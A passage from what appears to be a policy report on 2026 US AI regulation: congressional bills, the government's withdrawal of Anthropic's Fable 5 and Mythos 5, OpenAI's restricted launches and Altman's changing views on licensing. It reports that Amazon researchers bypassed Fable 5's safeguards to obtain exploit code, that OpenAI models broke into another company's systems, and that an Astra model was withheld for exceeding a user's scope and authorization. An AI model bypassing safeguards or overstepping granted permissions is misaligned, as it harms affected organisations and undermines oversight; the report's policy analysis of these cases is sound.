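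Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails", but the senators had not said publicly who would test models or whether anyone could stop a release. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive company, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the deal would let the industry police itself. It is unclear how the talks ended.

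Other senators wanted to go much further. Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill that would bar the release of models whose developers refused testing. Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the July incident.

### Why no law had passed by September

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it and had gone no further by 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to amend the bill in September, adding language on containing models, and vote on it that month. Committee approval would not guarantee a vote in the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared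 Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the floor by 17 September.

Preemption, or overriding state AI laws, was a large part of the problem. Republican opponents had already defeated an attempt at it in 2025, and populists such as Hawley did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory. Many Democrats also wanted to keep the state laws. Dropping preemption would have made a bill easier for these groups to accept, but removed much of the industry's reason to support it.

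Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, urged Congress not to let the dispute over preempting state laws block rules that had wider support, and noted that more than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed preemption. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which had objected to the preemption in the June draft, but the advice makes sense even for people who favour a national standard. Congress could pass the testing rules first and return to the question of state laws once the federal system worked.

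Many Democrats also preferred to wait for the elections, which might give them more control over the final law. Lieu told Semafor in June that states would have to act in the meantime. Delay therefore hurt these Democrats less than it hurt the companies, which were facing more state rules. Trahan disagreed with her colleagues and did not want to leave the rules to "a couple of powerful private companies". She was still pressing the House to act on 16 September, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

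Congress had little time to legislate before the elections, which made it easy to put off AI bills. In June, Semafor reported that only several weeks of active lawmaking remained. By mid-September the window was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked a reporter, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other unfinished work, including the budget.

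Caleb Max, who leads an AI industry association, told Semafor in June that a bill could pass if Trump endorsed it and quietened its critics on the right. Instead, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" on 14 September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). By then Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight. The industry could influence a bill's details but couldn't make Republican leaders pass one the president opposed.

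### After the elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. House Democrats had discussed a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony, although members of existing committees might resist losing influence to it.

The president can still veto bills that the new majority passes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a strict bill would need many Republican votes.

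Democrats nevertheless proposed stricter bills than those of the summer. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would not preempt stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills. It uses independent assessors and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, a Republican, was still talking to Trahan about the new version but had not formally joined it. He had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an override, so Trahan may have lost him as a partner by dropping it.

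The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Altman had asked Congress in June to reject such a requirement. Independent assessors would test the models.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor the bill and published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

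CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improved, or the resources used to improve them. It might, for example, limit Heron's developer to doubling its research computing each year. It could require meaningful human oversight as well, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI no such power.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in March 2027, the routine tests would probably begin around September 2028. By then, developers would probably have replaced most of the models that were on sale when it passed.

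None of the three bills follows OpenAI's plan for a mandatory government test that cannot block a release. That plan might still become a compromise between Democrats who want the government to have the power to block releases and a president who prefers voluntary review. In December, though, its supporters had no leading bill and no sign that Trump would sign one.

| Proposal | Who or what must undergo testing or audits? | Who does it? | Can the government stop a release? | State law | Position in early December 2026 |
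| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Private auditors | No | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Draft; the FRONTIER Act reworked its Commerce provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (the "audit bill") | Developers above the spending and revenue thresholds | Private auditors and, for the largest developers, licensed assessors | Yes, by emergency order | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Trahan has issued a revised version |
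| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Independent assessors | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws | Obernolte not formally a sponsor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing duty reported | Not applicable | Yes, by a shutdown order after a loss of control | No override reported | Not among the three leading bills |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune talks | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not among the three leading bills |
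| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models, before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Independent assessors | Yes, by refusing approval | Keeps stronger state laws | Introduced by Schiff in the Senate |

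## How the government controlled model releases from June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed the June order, which included a clause against licensing, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, it was approving the first customers for OpenAI's next model. The voluntary review described in the order didn't exist yet, because the agencies had until 1 August to design it.

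### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyberdefence. Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

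Senior officials first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily. He refused, arguing that a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing them. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

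The government did not publish the directive or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends these "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

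Export law was also a poor fit. Export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and that Commerce's export-control bureau has said potential access is not a release. Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

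Export controls restrict people by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous they are. Suppose Commerce sent the same letter about the imagined model Heron. An Ohio water company and an American criminal could both legally keep using Heron, but the water company's Canadian engineer could not. If the developer couldn't tell these users apart, it would have to cut off all of them, including the water company, which was using Heron to repair its own systems.

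### How Anthropic got the models back

White House officials initially told WIRED that Anthropic had to guarantee nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Lau and colleagues report that security experts said this might be impossible. Anthropic had said much the same when it launched Fable 5.

Anthropic also disputed that the bypass was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in showing this, but if the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

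The administration eventually accepted much less than a guarantee. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, somebody who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

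1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The classifier would still be useful, because Anthropic monitors for repeated attempts and says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier falls far short of what officials first demanded, which suggests they had no fixed standard when they issued the directive.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own reports were on hold, so the public learned of this finding from Anthropic.

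On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The agreement, which followed a dispute over one bypass, therefore gave the government some influence over models Anthropic hadn't built yet. Commerce could reimpose the controls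 if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That is a much vaguer goal than fixing a flaw in a safeguard.

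### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

OpenAI had already been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, including at Altman's White House meetings in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman was therefore discussing his next release with the White House in the same week that he was asking Congress not to require release approvals.

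OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 partners. The government's request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Stan writes that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

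The limited preview began on 26 June. In its announcement, OpenAI referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if the company only told officials whom it had chosen. But Altman described an approval in his message to staff. His version is probably more accurate, since Lau and colleagues also report that the White House vetted the partners.

Officials used no known legal power to restrict GPT-5.6. OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news". He also told employees in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model", as reported in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

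The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 reached the public the next day, after 13 days of restricted access. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He did not say what the changes were.

Five weeks after Altman asked Congress to reject release approvals, OpenAI had waited for one and changed its product. He told CNBC that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Thirteen days is fairly quick, but outsiders did not know what officials had asked for, so they could not judge whether the process was fair or understandable.

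### The voluntary framework

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline for finishing the framework for voluntary reviews. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The June order doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

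Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on White House meetings with companies on 4 August, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Combined with the order, they suggest a process like this:

- The developer and the government work out whether a model under development is covered. It has to be a closed model, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks.
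- The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the public release instead of early ones.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access in detail.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Chosen "trusted partners" get the model before the public does.

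The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" might cover the biological dangers of a model like Egret, which the order's cyber benchmark would miss. But its breadth also makes it harder for a developer to predict whether the government will want to see its model.

Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because its safeguards are in place and the results apply to the product people will use. But by then the developer may have announced a launch date and promised the model to customers, which gives it a strong reason to accept whatever officials ask for.

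The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. If Heron's developer planned to publish its weights, the framework would not cover Heron, even though nobody could recall the model after publication. Axios reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The timing doesn't prove that he obtained the exclusion, since the administration may have had its own reasons to protect American open models from Chinese competition.

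Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the White House comments on a draft. An article on the AI Now Institute's website also names Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details. A startup outside this group can't look up whether its next model would count. The administration hasn't identified the trusted partners or said whether foreign governments can be among them.

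In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House still hadn't published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could affect safety testing, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

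### The Astra review and the model OpenAI held back

The next known review was of OpenAI's Astra, the first model the company placed at its "critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI says this level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Altman confirmed the review in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, calling it a "productive process" and saying it was voluntary, "but we of course did it".

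Altman did not say how long the review took, what the testers found or whether OpenAI had changed anything. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public, but it isn't clear whether the reviewers were satisfied or had only advised the company. Altman had predicted in July that the next review would go more smoothly, and he was happier with this one. The process may have improved. OpenAI may also have learned how to get through it, which would give it an advantage over companies that had never seen the rules.

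In late September OpenAI itself decided not to release a new Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). In other words, it was too likely to go beyond the task or permissions a user had given it.

OpenAI gave up a product and attributed the decision to its own standard, which supports Altman's view that a developer can refuse a release without a government veto. A cyber benchmark might not have revealed the problem, because a model can be poor at hacking and still ignore its instructions. But OpenAI wrote the standard, could have lowered it, and judged the result itself. It also had an unusually strong reason to be careful after its models broke into another company's systems in July.

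Under OpenAI's plan for mandatory evaluation, CAISI might never test a model withdrawn like this, even if the company went on using it internally.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration maintains that its reviews are voluntary. According to Sobhan, it justified the restrictions by citing the danger that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models. On the day Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

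Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If Amazon's technique had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, officials could hardly have waited for Congress to pass a law. They also asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before ordering it to. But an emergency in June doesn't explain why the framework had to stay secret in October.

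About two weeks after Altman's visit, a bipartisan group of four House members objected to the export controls, asking Lutnick for their legal basis and a date for restoring access. Representative Lori Trahan said that appointees were deciding company by company who got new models, with no law, process or oversight.

In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and four other Democrats wrote to the administration to ask which standards it used, which agencies decided and how a company could appeal. They warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks price and the freedom to adapt open models matter more to those customers, but he agreed that the unpredictability makes things worse. European lawmakers called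 the shutdown a "kill switch" and said Europe should secure its own AI.

The two companies wanted different replacements. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that a standard of withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases if applied to every developer.

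Anthropic has started to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. It would consider how much a bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A scale like this could have given officials a better basis for their decision in June, though the government would need to check any standard written by the companies it applies to.

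### Whether this is licensing without a statute

Conner calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of the Lawfare article. Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues more fully that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. Officials now set standards for models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public can have them. The export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer.

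Some people on the right had reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's 26 June post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), described the order as creating a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Dean Ball, who was the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

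The claim fits some of the cases better than others.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means of control | Export control directive | Request from the White House | Voluntary review |
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release | Before release |
| Restriction | No access for foreign nationals | About 20 approved partners at launch | None known |
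| Length | 18 days | 13 days | Not public |
| Did access depend on consent? | Yes, by law for foreign users and in practice for everyone | Yes, in practice | Unclear |

The word "licensing" is almost literally accurate for Anthropic. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the controls as a licence requirement, which Commerce dropped in return for security commitments. The government in effect ran an approval process for GPT-5.6, although OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching without permission. Too little is known about Astra to say whether the word applies.

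The response to Amodei's refusal is the best evidence that these requests were not really voluntary. Officials asked him to withdraw the models, and when he said no, they ordered him to. OpenAI received a request two weeks later, and Altman is unlikely to have ignored what had just happened to his rival. But Axios reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic, so fear of export controls can't fully explain its cooperation.

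The comparison with licensing also has limits. A normal licensing system covers everyone who does the licensed activity, whereas the framework leaves out open models and probably many less advanced companies. Both known restrictions ended within three weeks. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

The arrangement is worse than licensing in one respect, because an applicant for a licence normally knows the requirements and can appeal against a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it is arbitrary and acts after release. The writer suspects that officials were less worried about the model than eager to punish Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models.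 The department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. That history makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it, particularly as the White House restricted OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, two weeks later.

Secrecy would make favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives the example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under an unpublished framework the Democrats might never find out.

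Courts offer only limited protection. Just Security argues that judges would quickly stop a mandatory approval scheme with no statutory basis. But a company has to sue first, and a developer that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason not to. The one known lawsuit over the export controls came from a customer, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech, which said losing access caused "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, leaving little time for a court to decide whether they were lawful.

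### What a law limited to evaluation would have changed

Altman's proposal would not have prevented the export controls, because it would have limited only CAISI's powers. The Commerce Secretary issued the directive under a different law.

Earlier testing would not necessarily have helped. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. That testing resembled the evaluation OpenAI wants, yet the government still restricted the model three days after release.

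A formal evaluation might have made a mistake less likely. Suppose CAISI had published a report on 9 June saying that narrow bypasses of Fable 5 were to be expected, and that none found so far gave attackers much they couldn't get from other models. When Amazon's report arrived, officials could have asked CAISI, as a neutral expert, whether Amazon's findings changed that conclusion. Congress would also have had a record against which to judge the officials' decision. But the Secretary would not have had to follow CAISI's advice.

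The GPT-5.6 case is even harder to prevent by law, because the White House only made a request. OpenAI's plan would have helped a little, because a statutory deadline and a right to release the model without penalty would have let Altman tell officials that the testing period was over. He would still have had to consider what else they could do to his company. Congress could help developers by requiring the government to put any such request in writing and report it to a congressional committee, and by banning retaliation against companies that refuse.

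For Astra, OpenAI's plan would mainly have made public the findings and the company's response, which are missing from Altman's accounts of both reviews.

To stop the government from controlling releases in other ways, Congress would have to explicitly limit export controls and similar powers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to do this and offered the Commerce Secretary a limited emergency power instead. Conner also wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, along with requirements for disclosure and access to the courts that apply whichever law the president uses.

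Altman did not ask for such a power. If Congress had ruled out export controls without replacing them, the government would have had no quick way to respond to a model as dangerous as officials feared Fable 5 was, and few presidents would sign a bill that did that. But if Congress had left export controls alone, Altman could have gotten everything he asked for in June and still needed the White House's permission to launch GPT-5.6.

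## Altman's and OpenAI's positions on licensing from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, three years before OpenAI needed the White House's permission to launch GPT-5.6, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that a prior approval process "would be disastrous". By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory federal rules, but not for licensing.

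These positions are easier to compare by asking whether a developer must have its model tested, who does the testing, whether the government can block a release, and what happens to state laws.

### The licence Altman proposed in 2023

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senators who later wrote the bill closest to an approval rule. In his opening statement, he said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. He was firmer under questioning, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence and asked whether AI tools should require one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this", Altman replied. He also agreed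 that the licensing agency should be able to revoke a licence.

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the licence.
- A model would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment. One would check whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
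- Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards, so that the public did not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Altman was proposing a full licence, the strictest of the four kinds of government control, but he did not want it for the models of 2023. He told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that it was meant for when developers approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, which "may take a long time". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where the threshold should be. Altman said the amount of computing used in training would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do. He suggested covering models that could help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. He did not mention hacking, which dominated the debate three years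 later. He also wanted to exempt startups, researchers and open-source developers from the strict regime.

His written proposals were more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". This wording allowed for a rule much weaker than a licence, since registration might only require a developer to tell the government about its model. Five weeks after the hearing, in *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Licence holders might have to assess the risks before deployment, so the developer would do at least some of the testing. He cited the same licensed industries as Markus Anderljung and colleagues did that year, including air travel and drug manufacturing.

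Kennedy also asked in writing for a list of the tests that a model must pass before release. Altman described how OpenAI made its own release decisions. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. Altman gave no pass mark that an agency could enforce. The agency he wanted would have had to develop many of its tests from scratch, and CAISI still had much of that work to do in 2026.

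Altman did not ask for a federal override of state law in his written testimony. He was more interested in international rules. He told Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois that the United States should act first but that effective control would have to be global, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought America's influence over the supply of AI chips could help persuade other countries to join.

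Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other industry leaders welcomed some oversight but warned against rules they saw as too heavy-handed. Still, he went further than the other company representative at the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, who opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

### California's bill and the request to the White House

Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman had proposed, and California tried to regulate the same models first. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess them for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill was milder than Altman's proposed licence because developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model.

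OpenAI opposed it anyway. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, the company argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation in California. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

OpenAI's objection was consistent with its call for a federal agency, but in practice it was opposing a bill that was close to becoming law in favour of federal rules that did not exist. OpenAI accepted voluntary testing that month under its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

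In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. It suggested a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, and asked for relief from state AI laws. Competition with China was central to its case. In a passage later quoted by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, OpenAI warned that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted works, and it argued that American companies should therefore be free to train on copyrighted material. The same reasoning applies to almost any rule that slows American developers and not Chinese ones.

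OpenAI was now asking for neither mandatory testing nor government power to block a release. It also wanted federal law to override state law, which Altman had not requested in 2023.

### The "disastrous" answer in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", his first congressional appearance since 2023. Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz of Texas opened the hearing by contrasting American freedom to innovate with European regulation. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

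Cruz asked Altman a loaded question. Cruz first said "standards" was often a code word for regulation, that European rules had killed Europe's technology industry, and that SB 1047 would have set up something like a California vehicle registry for AI models. He then asked how much it would harm America's chances in the AI race to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

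A person could reject what Cruz described and still support a quick, narrow licence for a few dangerous models. Altman did not make that distinction, although in 2023 he had proposed a form of prior approval, a test that a model must pass before deployment. He talked instead about the computing power, algorithms and data that developers need. He said that if rules stopped American companies from building products people wanted, people would use somebody else's. He was also "nervous about standards being set too early", but did not mind a government body adopting standards that the industry had already worked out.

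Some coverage overstated the scope of Altman's answer to Cruz. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that Altman had called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before rolling them out, but Cruz had asked only about government approval.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He thought some policy was good but could easily go too far, and he had become more afraid of that "as I have learned more about how the world works". He said people want products that are generally safe, and don't expect to do the safety testing themselves when they board an aeroplane. The example fits poorly with opposition to prior approval, because passengers can trust an aircraft partly because a regulator approved its design before it carried anyone. In 2023 Altman had cited air travel as an example of licensing.

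In 2023 Altman had told Hirono that the approach of AGI was the reason to have a licence, but his prepared statement in 2025 did not propose a licence, an agency or a required test. Most of its policy message was about building more infrastructure. "Infrastructure is destiny", wrote Altman (2025) in *Testimony of Sam Altman*. He also wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which had less than four years left.

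Altman still had some interest in testing. When Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said it was not needed but could be helpful. He was more favorable in his written answers, saying that NIST could improve the science of measuring what models can do and calling the AI Safety Institute a good model for a voluntary partnership. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked how Congress could enlarge the workforce that tests AI. Altman replied that the partnership "relies on skilled technical experts on the government side", and a year later he asked for more money for testing.

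Cruz ended by asking about a ten-year "learning period" for state AI regulation, or some other federal override. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but said one federal approach with a "light touch" sounded great. Under this position, the developer of Heron, the imagined model that can attack water plants, could invite government testers and then release the model regardless of what they found. A light federal law might also stop California from adding a stricter rule.

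### The return of mandatory rules in 2026

In June 2026, Altman asked Congress not to require government approval for AI model releases and to fund more testing at the Commerce Department. OpenAI's blueprint again called for mandatory testing, which CAISI would run without the power to refuse a release. It also proposed that federal law override state laws on the same risks.

On 9 September OpenAI made mandatory requirements its main message. Lehane wrote that AI that speeds up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He referred to the blueprint for most of the details, but added that developers should have to monitor their models for misalignment, "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", and notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing.

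The word "demonstrate" could be important, but Lehane did not say who would judge the demonstration. The rule would amount to an approval requirement if a regulator could reject the demonstration and keep Heron off the market, but it would be another disclosure rule if the developer only had to file a document.

OpenAI's approach to the states had softened as well. Two of the four California bills it endorsed that day dealt with independent assessors and AI auditors. Lehane said OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four but reconsidered after "the recent jump in capabilities". He still wanted Congress to turn the states' common rules into a national law. But he did not repeat the blueprint's call to override state laws, and he wrote that aligning those laws with one another should not mean freezing them.

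### Whether OpenAI's "gate" can stop a release

Stanciuc listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the requirements OpenAI wanted from Congress. That would have been a significant change, since the word "gate" suggests that a model that failed the evaluation could not be deployed.

In Lehane's own text, the gate appears in a list of safeguards that OpenAI had already introduced for its Astra model. The company required an alignment evaluation before "broader internal deployment", meaning before more of its own staff and systems could use Astra. Lehane did not ask Congress to require such a gate of every developer, and OpenAI's came well before any public release.

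An internal gate can still be useful. If tests showed that Heron did not follow its instructions, the gate could keep it away from most of the company's systems. But OpenAI would choose the test, set the pass mark and decide whether to make an exception. A government evaluator would take part in the decision only if OpenAI invited one.

The gate therefore gives the government no power to stop a release, and Lehane did not request such a power elsewhere in the post. He wrote that "we will slow or stop" unsafe systems, with "we" meaning OpenAI. He wanted shared safety bars from governments but did not say who would enforce them. He also promised to support serious bills even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. At the time, Congress had before it the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which included an emergency power to stop models. OpenAI may have been willing to accept a power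 like that, although it was not asking for one.

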